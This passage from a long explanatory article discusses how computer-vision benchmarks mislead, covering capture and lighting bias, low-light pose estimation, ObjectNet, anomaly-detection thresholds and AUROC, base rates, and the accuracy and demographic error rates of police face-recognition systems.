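The network might have recognized each collection by its file compression or some other technical trace. Liu and He tested this by damaging all the pictures, in both training and testing. Accuracy was still 78.1% after heavy blurring and 68.4% after shrinking the pictures to 32 × 32 pixels, which should destroy most such traces. When they made three artificial "datasets" by drawing at random from a single collection, accuracy on new pictures fell to the level of guessing, as it should when the sets have no systematic differences. The volunteers mentioned people and scenery as signs of YFCC, and white backgrounds and single products as signs of DataComp. Liu and He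 concede that it remains largely unclear what the network itself used.

A network that can identify a picture's source may not rely on the same features to identify an animal. In an experiment closer to practice, Liu and He trained a separate network, without labels, on each of six collections. On every collection, the network trained on it had the lowest error. Training on an equal mixture of all six gave the lowest average error, without increasing the total number of pictures.

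### Light and camera settings

Lighting is one part of capture bias that researchers can measure, because many cameras store their settings in the picture file. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, collected these records for 13 datasets with 1.3 billion pictures between them, including ImageNet and COCO, a common benchmark for locating objects. They summarised the settings as an exposure value,

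EV = log₂(N²/t) − log₂(ISO/100),

where t is the exposure time in seconds, ISO is the sensitivity setting and N is the f-number, which is larger when the lens opening is smaller. An f-number of 5.6, an exposure of 1/125 second and ISO 200 give an EV of about 11. If the camera has exposed the picture properly, a higher value means a brighter scene, and each step of one means twice as much light.

Most of the pictures were taken in well-lit places, indoors or outdoors, and cameras had set the exposure automatically for 72% of them. This finding is based on only the 44.7 million pictures, about 3%, that still had all three settings. The sample is also uneven, because 62% of one Flickr collection kept them but only 4% of ImageNet did. Pictures that lost their records may differ from those that kept them, though there is no obvious reason they would be much darker.

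To test whether the bias matters, Kotseruba and Tsotsos photographed objects in a blacked-out room with two lamps. They set the light to 1,000 lux, roughly an overcast day, or 10 lux, roughly twilight, and ran a camera on a tripod through every combination of 18 exposure times, seven ISO settings and five lens openings. They used ten kinds of object, such as cups, ties and laptops, all found in ImageNet and COCO. Each of the 100 scenes had two to five objects of one kind in normal positions on a plain grey cloth. After discarding pictures that were almost entirely black or white, they had 37,558 left. They tested 52 models on these pictures: 23 that classify pictures, 16 that locate objects and 13 vision-language models.

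Only two of the 23 classifiers, both of the CLIP type, did about as well on average as on ImageNet. For the others, accuracy fell by 10% to 50%. These averages give equal weight to settings that no photographer would choose, so they do not estimate the loss in ordinary use. On pictures within two steps of the best exposure, eight of the ten strongest classifiers matched or beat their ImageNet scores. Outside that range accuracy fell, and it fell further in dark pictures than in overexposed ones. The large models lost the least accuracy. One CLIP-type network, trained on two billion web pictures, was still right on more than 70% of pictures that were nearly all black or nearly all white.

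Most models trained on ImageNet recognised fewer than 30% of the phones and often called them iPods. These errors came from the training pictures rather than the light. ImageNet's phone pictures mostly show flip phones and models with keyboards, while its iPod class includes devices that look like modern phones.

Models that locate objects were more sensitive to exposure, and their results declined even within the well-exposed range. They did worse on overexposed pictures than on dark ones, the opposite of the classifiers. Most of their errors came from failing to recognise an object, not from misplacing it. It is unclear whether SNAP was harder for them than COCO, because the study reports higher scores on COCO in its main text but higher scores on SNAP in its appendix.

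Some of the tripod shots were nearly identical despite different camera settings, because a long exposure at low sensitivity can produce almost the same picture as a short one at high sensitivity. Even the five best classifiers gave inconsistent answers for nearly 10% of these sets of near-identical pictures. *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision* (2019) describes an earlier experiment that found a similar dependence on camera settings in older vision algorithms.

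Kotseruba and Tsotsos asked 43 people and 13 vision-language models what kind of object a picture showed and how many there were. The people averaged 66% over all exposures, and four models equalled or beat that, the best with 77%. At the best exposure, however, people reached 89% and the three best models between 77% and 80%. People kept most of their accuracy on overexposed pictures but could only guess on the darkest ones. The display is probably the reason, since two very low pixel values look equally black on a screen but reach a model as different numbers.

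The comparison put both people and models at a disadvantage. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a blank mask, and models lost credit for right answers in the wrong format. All the models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so stronger ones may well have closed the gap at good exposures. When the task was only to pick the kind of object from a list, the four best models already did better than people.

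### Why a dim picture is not just a darker one

SNAP's objects stood still, so the camera could make up for poor light with a longer exposure. A car camera or a photographer at a party cannot always do that. The bright room needed an exposure of 1/125 second at f-number 5.6 and ISO 200. In the dim room, where a well-exposed picture had an EV of about 5, the formula above gives about half a second with the same f-number and ISO, and anyone who moves during that time will be blurred.

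The alternative is a short exposure that the camera or a program brightens afterwards. Light arrives as separate photons, and their number varies by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average. A pixel that catches 10,000 photons is typically off by 100, or 1%, while one that catches 100 is typically off by 10, or 10%. Multiplying the result by 100 restores the brightness but leaves the error at 10%, so smooth surfaces look grainy.

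Detail can also vanish because pixel values are whole numbers. In the darkest test pictures from *Human Pose Estimation in Extremely Low-Light Conditions* (Lee, Rim and colleagues, 2023), the average pixel value is 0.9 out of 255. Brightening them thirtyfold turns values of 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 30 and 60, with no values in between.

Night scenes often also contain strong lamps, and some of their light scatters inside the lens and spreads across the picture. If a coat reflects 20 units of light and the wall behind it reflects 100, the wall is five times as bright. Adding 80 units of stray light to both reduces the ratio to 1.8, so the coat's outline is much fainter even though the whole picture is brighter. To study such effects, Hanji, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *HDR4CV*, built scenes from cardboard faces and model cars. They filmed each scene under even light, under simulated night lighting,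 with harsh contrast between light and shadow, and with a lamp shining towards the camera.

Low-light pictures are rare in benchmarks partly because they are hard to label. An annotator cannot mark the position of a knee that is too dark to see. Hanji and colleagues avoided this problem by running each vision system on the evenly lit version of a picture and using its output as the answer for the other three versions. This requires no manual labelling, but it measures only how much the output changes, so it misses any mistake the system makes in every light.

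Lee and colleagues wanted correct labels for pose estimation, the task of locating a person's joints in a picture. They built a device that splits the light from one lens between two cameras, with a filter in front of one camera that lets through 1% of the light. Annotators marked the joints on the bright picture, and the labels carried over to the dark one. The team collected 2,556 pairs this way. Because the dark pictures were filtered daytime and indoor scenes, the team added 360 photographs taken at night with two other cameras and labelled those by hand.

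A network trained only on the bright pictures scored 68.8 for average precision on bright test pictures and 23.5 on the least dark of three low-light sets. A network trained only on dark pictures scored 32.6 on that set and 1.6 on bright pictures. The best method in the study, which trained on the pairs, scored 68.5 on bright pictures and 42.3 on dark ones. It therefore recovered 19 of the 45 points that the first network lost on dark pictures. Much of the remaining gap may be due to information lost from the dark pictures.

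Training may not require labelled dark pictures. *UDAPose* (Chen, Ai and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add the noise and darkness of real low-light pictures to well-lit, labelled ones, then trained a network on the results. The table shows average precision when the network also has to find the people, a harder task than the one behind the figures above.

| Training pictures | Well lit | Dark | Darker | Darkest | At night, two cameras |
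|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well lit only | 60.1 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 11.3 and 13.4 |
| About 2,000 well-lit pictures, artificially darkened | 67.3 | 38.7 | 28.0 | 11.7 | 55.0 and 47.9 |
| About 12,000 well-lit pictures, artificially darkened | 71.7 | 47.9 | 37.2 | 19.4 | 70.5 and 69.7 |

The fall from 60.1 to 3.4 is an extreme case. People can hardly see anything in most of these pictures, and Lee and colleagues measured 15.3 on the same dark set with a different network. The last column matters more to anyone planning to use such a system at night. Results on night photographs rose almost to the well-lit level, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the scenes differ. The second and third rows also differ in the network, which Chen and colleagues modified to rely less on the picture where a joint is barely visible. Most of the gain over the first row, however, came from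 the darkened training pictures.

### Household objects from unusual angles

Light and camera settings can be varied by machine. Doing the same for the position of an object takes people.

 Barbu and colleagues hired 5,982 of them through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to photograph things in their own homes for the ObjectNet benchmark. An app described an object in a few words, without an example picture that might have suggested a typical one. It then drew three things at random:

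- the room: kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom;
- the camera angle: from above, from the side or at 45 degrees;
- one of 50 rotations of the object.

The phone showed a tilted box over the camera image, and the worker turned the object to match it. A chair might end up on its back in a bathroom. Random selection largely breaks the link between an object and its usual surroundings, but some of the link remains because some objects are hard to turn and some kinds tend to have a particular colour.

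The team kept 50,000 of the 95,824 pictures the workers sent in. These show 313 kinds of object. Many of the rejected pictures were photographs of a screen, sent by workers who did not have the object. The team told its checkers to reject a picture only if it clearly broke the rules, to avoid the usual selection of easy pictures.

Barbu and colleagues tested six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 on the 113 kinds of object that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. Newer networks did better on both benchmarks, but the gap stayed large. The drop is more striking because ObjectNet's pictures are easy in other ways, with the object usually near the centre and little in front of it. But they differ from ImageNet's in more than the three controls, since all of them are phone photos taken in ordinary indoor lighting.

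Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the networks had to name one object in a scene that often contained several. A network that answers "table" for a picture of a banana on a table is marked wrong, even though the picture does show a table. When he cropped the pictures to the labelled object, accuracy rose by about 10 to 15 percentage points over the published results, and by 20 to 30 points over his own results on whole pictures. For bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. In his longer reply, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), Borji concludes that even a gain of 25 points over the best published result would leave accuracy lower than on ImageNet.

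Cropping settles which object the question is about, but it also removes most of the unusual background and makes the object larger, so resolving ambiguous labels does not account for all the recovered points. When a system is deployed, nobody draws a box around the object for it.

The best models no longer drop 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet. When OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021, it reported that the strongest version scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 72.3% on ObjectNet, a drop of only four points. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet also scored 76.2% on ImageNet but only 32.6% on ObjectNet, a difference that comparing the two models' ImageNet scores would not have revealed.

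## How the choice of threshold changes the apparent accuracy

The same system can appear more or less accurate on the same pictures, depending on the threshold. In factory inspection, for example, defects are rare and nobody can foresee all of them, so a common kind of detector learns only from pictures of good parts. It computes an anomaly score for each new part, usually a measure of how much the part's picture differs from those of good parts, and rejects the part if the score is above the threshold.

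Suppose good parts score on a normal, bell-shaped curve with mean 0 and defective parts on one with mean 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Each threshold then gives a different pair of errors:

| Threshold | Good parts rejected | Defective parts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 15.9% |

Changing the threshold cannot reduce false alarms and missed detections at the same time. In *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026), one detector tested on simulated data missed 1.69% of faults when the threshold allowed a 5% false-alarm rate. When the threshold allowed 5% of faults to be missed, the false-alarm rate was 1.42%.

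### The ROC curve and its area

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. As the threshold falls, both rates rise from 0%, where the system flags nothing, to 100%, where it flags everything. The roadside camera's result, 90% of the cows caught with a false positive rate of 5%, is one point on such a curve.

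The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes the curve in one number. It is 1 for a system that separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 for one that guesses. It also equals the probability that a random defective part scores higher than a random good one, with ties counting half. If two defective parts score 0.9 and 0.6 and three good ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the defective part scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the area is 5/6, or 0.83. In the example with the normal curves, the difference between two such scores has mean 5 and standard deviation √2, so the area is Φ(5/√2) = 0.9998, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

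Suppose a lamp ages and the dimmer light adds 1 to every score. The scores keep their order, so the area under the ROC curve is still 0.9998. But with the threshold still at 3, false alarms rise from about 13 to about 228 in every 10,000 good parts. If the owner noticed the change, she could restore the original rate by raising the threshold to 4.

The area does change when the light changes for only some of the parts. If dim light added 5 to every score, the area would again be 0.9998, but a threshold of 3 would reject 98% of the good parts. If it added 5 to the scores of a random half of the parts, dimly lit good parts would score like brightly lit defective ones, and the area would fall to 0.87.

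Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, ran a mixed test on pictures of products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They randomly left some test pictures unchanged, darkened others and shrank the object in the rest. The AUROC of CSAD, one of the best detectors, fell from 97.7% to 68.1%. The AUROC of a classifier they trained on good pictures and artificial defects, without any darkening or shrinking, fell only from 93.2% to 92.5%, so a detector need not be as sensitive to these changes as CSAD.

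In *ShiftSplit-AD*, Muhamath (2026) set a threshold that rejected 5% of the good bottles in clean pictures. After he added random noise to the pictures, the same threshold rejected all of them. Unlike in the lamp example, noise also disturbed the ranking. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.73 when pictures of both good and defective bottles had noise. The bottles were an extreme case, since noise hardly changed the average AUROC for four other products.

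### Choosing the threshold on the test pictures

Muhamath's bottles come from MVTec AD, the standard benchmark for this task. The German machine-vision software company MVTec built it from over 5,000 pictures of 15 kinds of objects and materials. The best detectors now have an AUROC above 99.9% on it, according to *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chip maker Intel.

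Researchers often report a second number, the best F1 over all thresholds. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, another name for the true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Researchers find the best F1 by trying every threshold on the test images and keeping the one that gives the highest score. *MambaADv2* (2026), for example, reports a perfect 100 on bottles for best F1, AUROC and a third measure that also needs no fixed threshold. Choosing a threshold this way requires the test labels, which a factory does not have for the parts it is about to inspect.

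Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi measured how much this practice can matter in *The Threshold Paradox*. Dinomaly, a leading detector, was 98% accurate on MVTec AD with a threshold tuned on the test labels. With a threshold derived only from good training pictures, it was 79% accurate. It still caught practically every defect, so nearly all its errors were false alarms. The test set has 1,725 pictures, of which 1,257 show a defect and 468 do not, according to the counts in *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026). An accuracy of 79% therefore means that Dinomaly rejected roughly three quarters of the good parts. Its F1 was 0.87, only slightly above the 0.84 that a system would score by rejecting every part.

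Much of that fall came from setting the threshold poorly. The training pictures scored systematically lower than new good parts, so a threshold based on them was too low. Cools and colleagues held back a quarter of the good training pictures to set the threshold for their own extension of Dinomaly, and its accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%.

A threshold chosen using test labels also depends on which defects the test contains. Cools and colleagues tuned a threshold for floor tiles after leaving out two related kinds of surface damage, and it missed 28 of the 30 tiles with that damage. When they included those tiles in the tuning, the threshold missed none. For leather, a threshold tuned on a tenth of the defects missed 30 of the full set of 92.

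When most test pictures show defects, even a random model can get a high best F1. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), a report on a 2025 competition, lists a score of 77.33% for a random model on MVTec LOCO AD, the benchmark that Efe and Temizel used. WinCLIP, a real detector, scored 78.04%, and the winner scored 93.61%. A reader who did not know the random model's score might take 78% for a decent result.

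The best F1 across all thresholds can help a developer find out what went wrong, as long as it is openly treated as an upper limit. *CRAFTIIF* (2026), a paper on sensor readings, compares it with the F1 a detector actually achieved. A large gap points to a badly set threshold. If even the best F1 is low, no threshold would have helped.

### Reporting only the ranking

AUROC needs no threshold, so it avoids the problem of test labels, but a buyer learns little from it about the errors to expect. Baitieva and colleagues therefore also measured how many good parts a detector can pass automatically if it may miss 2% of the defective ones. They compared eight detectors on pictures from a real production line with more than 20 types of defect. PatchCore, which is widely used, had the highest AUROC, 88.0%, but could pass only 16.5% of the good parts, leaving people to check the rest. MMR had a slightly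 lower AUROC, 87.6%, but could pass 27.6% of the good parts, so the factory would have been better off with MMR.

The two numbers can differ because the area under the curve includes thresholds that the factory would never use. A few defective parts that look almost normal lower the area only slightly. But to miss no more than 2% of defective parts, the factory has to lower the threshold until it flags most of these parts, along with many good ones.

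*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) tested three detectors on pictures from *ISP-AD*, a collection of screen-printing defects, with thresholds fixed beforehand to aim for at most 10% false alarms. In one set of pictures, a detector with an AUROC of 0.974 caught 70.7% of the small point defects and one with 0.893 caught 26.3%, although both rejected about 7% of the good parts. The AUROC figures also cover other types of defect, so they are not strictly comparable with the catch rates. Perhaps more telling, when Deng made three different draws of good pictures for building the first detector and setting its threshold, its AUROC varied by about 0.006 while its catch rate ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

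### When a near miss counts as a hit

Systems that locate objects need a second threshold for how closely the predicted region must match the true one. The usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A common rule counts a detection as correct if its IoU is 50% or more.

If a predicted box is the same size as a true box of 100 by 100 pixels but sits 33 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 67 × 100 = 6,700 pixels and together cover 13,300. The IoU is therefore 50.4%, and the detection counts as correct under a 50% threshold even though about a third of the true box lies outside the predicted one. A detector that always made this error would score 100% at that threshold and 0% at a 75% threshold. The looser threshold is sensible for a system that counts cars, but a robot arm that has to grip the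 object needs the stricter one.

Defect detectors often produce a heat map, with an anomaly score for every pixel. INP-Former, a detector from 2025, has a pixel-level AUROC of 98.5% on MVTec AD. A detector with a score this high can still mark many normal pixels as defects, because nearly all pixels are normal. In a picture of a million pixels with a scratch covering 1,000 of them, a false positive rate of 1% marks 9,990 normal pixels, about ten times the area of the scratch. When *Learning Topology-Aware Representations via Test-Time Adaptation for Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) turned heat maps from several detectors into definite outlines on the same benchmark, the best average IoU was 0.425, below even the lenient 50% threshold.

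Some studies count a defect as located if a high-scoring spot touches it at all. To check how often this happens by chance, Deng compared each heat map with the defects marked on other pictures. For the detector that caught 70.7% of the defects, 68.7% of the defects both raised an alarm and touched a high-scoring spot, compared with 68.0% when defects from other pictures were used. Contact was therefore hardly any evidence that the detector had found the defect, presumably because defects in these pictures tend to lie in similar places. It was better evidence on pictures of magnetic tiles, where it occurred in 26.0% of cases with the right defects and 5.8% with defects from other pictures.

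ImageNet's top-5 rule also hides confusion between similar classes, which matters to anyone who needs a single answer. If a network can narrow a dog down to ten similar terrier breeds but can only guess among them, it will be right 10% of the time with one guess and 50% of the time with five.

### More positives than in the world

A test with many defects makes alarms look more trustworthy than they will be in use. If a share π of all cases is real, the precision is

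precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Consider a system that searches a crowd for wanted people, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| | Half-and-half test | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sought | 5,000 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 4,500 | 9 |
| False alarms | 5 | about 10 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 99.9% | about 47% |

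Only the mix of matches and non-matches has changed. The two error rates are the same, and so is the ROC curve, which depends only on them. Police forces have to allow for the mix when they set a threshold for face matching.

In MVTec AD, 73% of the test images show a defect, while in a factory the share might be one part in a thousand. In the lamp example, dim light would lower precision from 99.95% to 99.2% at the benchmark's defect rate, and hardly anyone would notice. At one defect per thousand parts, precision would fall from 42% to 4%, and workers checking the rejected parts would find 23 good ones for every defective one.

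### Fixing the threshold in advance

By 2025 the leading methods on MVTec AD often scored within a percentage point of each other at locating defects. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark with more than 8,000 pictures of eight new products. The pictures include transparent vials, overlapping objects and extremely small defects. Each product appears under at least four lighting conditions, such as underexposure, overexposure and extra lamps (listed in *SuperAD*, 2025). MVTec keeps the correct answers for the main test pictures secret and scores results on its own server.

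The 2025 competition required entrants to upload finished defect outlines as well as heat maps, so they had to choose a threshold without seeing the answers. The score was F1 over all pixels, averaged over the eight products. One hidden set used the same lighting as the training pictures, and the other showed the same scenes under a mixture of familiar and new lighting.

| Detector | F1, usual lighting | F1, mixed lighting |
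|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| ISVL, winner in 2025 | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD, May 2026 | 57.4% | 54.4% |

The last row comes from *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026). To set the threshold, they held back an eighth of the good training pictures, found the score that 95% of the values in those pictures' heat maps stayed below, and multiplied it by a constant of about 1.3 to 1.5. SuperAD, the method it builds on, used labelled test pictures to choose a separate threshold for each product.

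The 57% is an F1 for outlines and the 99.9% on MVTec AD is a ranking score for whole pictures, so the difference between them should not be blamed on the threshold. For a fairer comparison, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, trained INP-Former on each benchmark and measured a whole-picture AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD and 63.4% on the public test pictures of MVTec AD 2. AUROC involves no threshold, so the fall must come from the pictures themselves, though part of it may be because they shrank each picture to 392 × 392 pixels, which can erase a tiny defect.

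Changed lighting also explains less of the difficulty than it used to. MSFlow lost more than half its F1 under mixed lighting, but SuperADD, for which Roming and colleagues had randomly brightened and darkened the training pictures, lost only about 5% on average. On drinks cans, however, SuperADD's F1 fell from 11.6% to 0.4%.

Setting a threshold in advance also requires enough good parts. Suppose the owner sets it at the highest score among m good parts and wants at most a share α of future good parts to exceed it. The chance that the threshold is too low is (1 − α)^m. Deng calculates that she needs 299 good parts to keep this chance below 5% for α = 1%. The same formula gives 2,995 for α = 0.1%. With 150 parts, the smallest α she can guarantee at the same 5% risk is 1.98%. The guarantee assumes that the parts are independent and conditions don't change, so it no longer holds once the lamp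 ages.

### The case for leaving the threshold out

None of this makes AUROC a bad way to compare methods. The right threshold depends on what each error costs, and researchers who publish a detector do not know who will use it. If a missed defect costs k times as much as a false alarm, the cheapest threshold in the example with the normal curves is

t = 2.5 + (1/5) × ln((1 − π)/(πk)).

With one defective part per thousand, the best threshold is 3.9 if both errors cost the same and 3.0 if a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. A maker of brake parts might put that ratio at 1,000, which lowers the threshold to 2.5. A benchmark that fixed one of these thresholds would favour methods that suit one kind of customer, while the area under the ROC curve compares methods over the whole range of thresholds.

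A measure with a fixed threshold also combines how well a model separates good parts from bad with how well the threshold is placed. Dinomaly separated the parts very well, so its 79% accuracy reflects the placement of the threshold more than the separation. A buyer with a few hundred good parts can often reset the threshold.

Averaging over thresholds is harder to defend when everyone agrees on roughly where the threshold must lie. No factory will accept a detector that marks 30% of the normal surface as defective, yet a common measure for heat maps averages over false positive rates up to that level. It measures how much of each defect the map covers as the share of normal pixels it marks increases. Liang and Osorio Rivera scored the same INP-Former maps of MVTec AD 2 with two limits on the false positive rate. The score was 54.9% with a limit of 30% and 26.7% with the stricter 5% limit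 used for MVTec AD 2.

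## Face recognition in tests and in police use

Face recognition software computes a score for how alike two faces are. Police use it in two main ways. In a retrospective search, an officer takes a picture from a security camera or a phone and searches for the same face in photographs of people police have held in custody. In live recognition, a street camera compares each passer-by with a watchlist of wanted people. Testers can separately vary picture quality, the score required for a match and the number of faces on file, so they can find out why a high test score does or does not carry over to real use more easily than in most uses of computer vision.

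### How false matches grow with the database

A phone that unlocks for its owner makes one comparison. A police search is one-to-many, meaning the software compares the new picture, called the probe, with every picture on file and returns the most similar ones, usually only those above a similarity threshold. A true positive is a search for someone on file that returns the right person, and a false positive is a search for someone not on file that returns anyone.

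Suppose two pictures of different people score above the threshold with probability p. If the comparisons are independent, a search of N pictures returns at least one false match with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N,

which is close to N × p as long as that product is small. With p at one in 10 million:

| Pictures on file | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| 18,000 | 0.18% |
| 180,000 | 1.8% |
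| 19 million | 85% |

The software is equally good at telling two faces apart in all three rows. The true positive rate also hardly changes, because the right person's score does not depend on who else is on file.

The first row matches a London watchlist in size. The last matches the UK's Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody pictures, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Police search the database around 25,000 times a month, using an algorithm from the company Cognitec.

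### The Cognitec test

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested that algorithm for the government in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, added one picture of each to a file of about 180,000 real custody pictures, and searched the file with 3,513 other pictures of the same people.

With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.9%. In two others the right person came second, and the software could not process the remaining picture. But a search without a threshold returns a list of candidates even when the person is not on file, so that rate is useful only if an officer can pick the right face from the list and can tell when none is right.

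The laboratory counted false matches by running 3,914 searches for volunteers after removing their pictures from the file. The table gives the results at five thresholds.

| Threshold | People on file found | False positive rate, everyone | White subjects | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
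| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise this system as finding 99.8% of people or as making no false matches, but not both at the same threshold.

The differences between groups also depend on the threshold. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. The test included only 60 Black women, and the standard error of their rate is 2.6 points. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but chance cannot explain a gap this wide. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the system missed more people in some groups than in others. It found 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of white subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects, compared with about 99% of each group at 0.80.

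When a search returns a false match, police may treat the person in the custody picture as a suspect. Who faces this risk depends partly on whom the police are looking for. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates when all groups were searched for equally often. When the laboratory weighted the searches by arrest numbers, their share fell to 9%, and white men's share rose from 4% to 29%.

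The national file is about 105 times as large as the test file, so by the formula above, a false positive rate of 0.2% in the test would become about 19% in the national file. That estimate assumes the same balanced mix of people as in the test. Most of the people police arrest are white men, who had far fewer false matches, so the true figure could be much lower. At 0.90, the test produced no false matches in 3,914 searches, but that result is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.08%, which would be about 8% in the national file.

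### Portraits and camera stills

All the volunteers' pictures were in focus, with the eyes open and the whole face visible. If a picture was blurred, the photographer took another. The subject faced the camera in every picture except the selfies. After cropping, each picture was 1,000 pixels wide and high, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. But most pictures had uneven lighting, and volunteers could wear sunglasses and hats. When a result looked odd, the testers could mark the position of the eyes by hand and search again, which they did for 28 pictures.

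According to the Home Office, police usually search with pictures from security cameras, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media. If a security camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers a shop entrance six metres across, each metre gets 320 pixels. A person's eyes are roughly 6.3 centimetres apart, which is about 20 pixels in that picture, compared with 200 in the test. To get 200 pixels, the camera would have to cover a strip only 60 centimetres wide. Enlarging the still afterwards adds pixels but no detail.

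The Home Office states that the algorithm returns the right person in over 99% of searches "at the operational setting used by police", provided the person is on file. That figure comes from the volunteers' pictures. The laboratory warned that scores can change with picture quality, so police might have to adjust the threshold to suit the pictures they use. It did not measure the true positive rate on security camera stills, which would have been more useful to an investigator.

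The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive results from 4,006 searches by Police Scotland, or about 2%. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* attributes the low figure to picture quality and notes that the national database uses the same Cognitec version that the laboratory tested. Poor pictures probably contributed, but nobody knows how many of the people in those pictures were on file, so these results can't give the true positive rate.

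### Walking past a camera in July

Live recognition is harder to test because people move and do not pose. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Volunteers had walked past the cameras among the crowd, most of them about ten times. A scanner had recorded every walk, so the testers knew who had passed and when, and could count the people the software missed.

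They compared the faces in the video with a watchlist of about 180,000 pictures, much longer than any police had used in the street. They estimated the results for a shorter list with a rule that follows from N × p: a tenth of the pictures gives a tenth of the false alerts, and the true positive rate stays about the same. The last two columns come from this rule.

| Threshold | People on the watchlist found | False alerts, 180,000 pictures | Expected false alerts per 100,000 passers-by, 18,000 pictures | Expected false alerts per 100,000 passers-by, 1,800 pictures |
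|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 52 | 5 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 17 | 2 |
| 63 | 83.1% | none | fewer than 5 | fewer than 1 |

The laboratory also found that raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halved the false alerts. A force that made its watchlist ten times longer would therefore have to raise the threshold by nearly 12 points to keep the same number of false alerts. In this test, that would have lowered the true positive rate by five to seven percentage points.

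The false alert rates are rough estimates. At threshold 55, all seven false alerts came from three people who walked past repeatedly. The laboratory judged the algorithm equitable at this threshold because the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but with only three people, a difference would have had to be very large to be significant. At threshold 50, there were 21 false alerts and the differences were significant. The expected rate for Black women with 18,000 pictures was 0.27%, while national police guidance suggests keeping the rate below 0.1% in most situations, so the laboratory did not consider the algorithm equitable at that setting.

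At threshold 55, the share of people the software found ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. Some of this variation may reflect who took part, since more Black volunteers came on the best day and the software found them slightly more often. But results also varied within Oxford Street, where they were 84%, 91% and 85% on the three days. A force that had tested on a single day could have got a result several points too high or too low.

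The laboratory describes all five days as "bright and sunny". This is capture bias in an otherwise unusually realistic test, and the results don't show how well the software works in rain or on a December evening. The watchlist pictures were also better than those police normally have. The testers used studio-style portraits taken on the same day as the walk, while a custody picture may be years old. They also asked volunteers not to look down at their phones. These choices probably raised the share of people found. On the other hand, volunteers wore sunhats and sunglasses if they wished, and they walked among real crowds.

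### What the American tests measure

Suppliers and police forces often cite the tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which compares hundreds of algorithms on the same pictures. The best ones reach 99.95% accuracy. Three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, argue that such figures do not reflect how the technology performs in the real world. They have three objections:

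- The pictures are too good. Most are mugshots, and 14% come from webcams at service desks. There are no half-hidden faces in the rain.
- The files are too small. NIST searches up to 12 million faces, while some systems search hundreds of millions from the internet.
- The people in test sets may not resemble those whom police scan. The researchers' example is British: children of 12 to 18 were under-represented in a National Physical Laboratory test, and younger ones were absent.

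NIST describes its results more narrowly than others do when they quote them. It reports error rates separately for each kind of picture, and it distinguishes searches in which a person looks through a ranked list from searches with a threshold. For threshold searches, it gives the share of people missed at a fixed false positive rate. In its 2019 report on demographic effects, NIST advised system owners to measure accuracy on their own pictures because results differ so much between algorithms. The Oxford researchers also want tests designed for particular uses, so the two sides disagree less about what the tests measure than the headline suggests.

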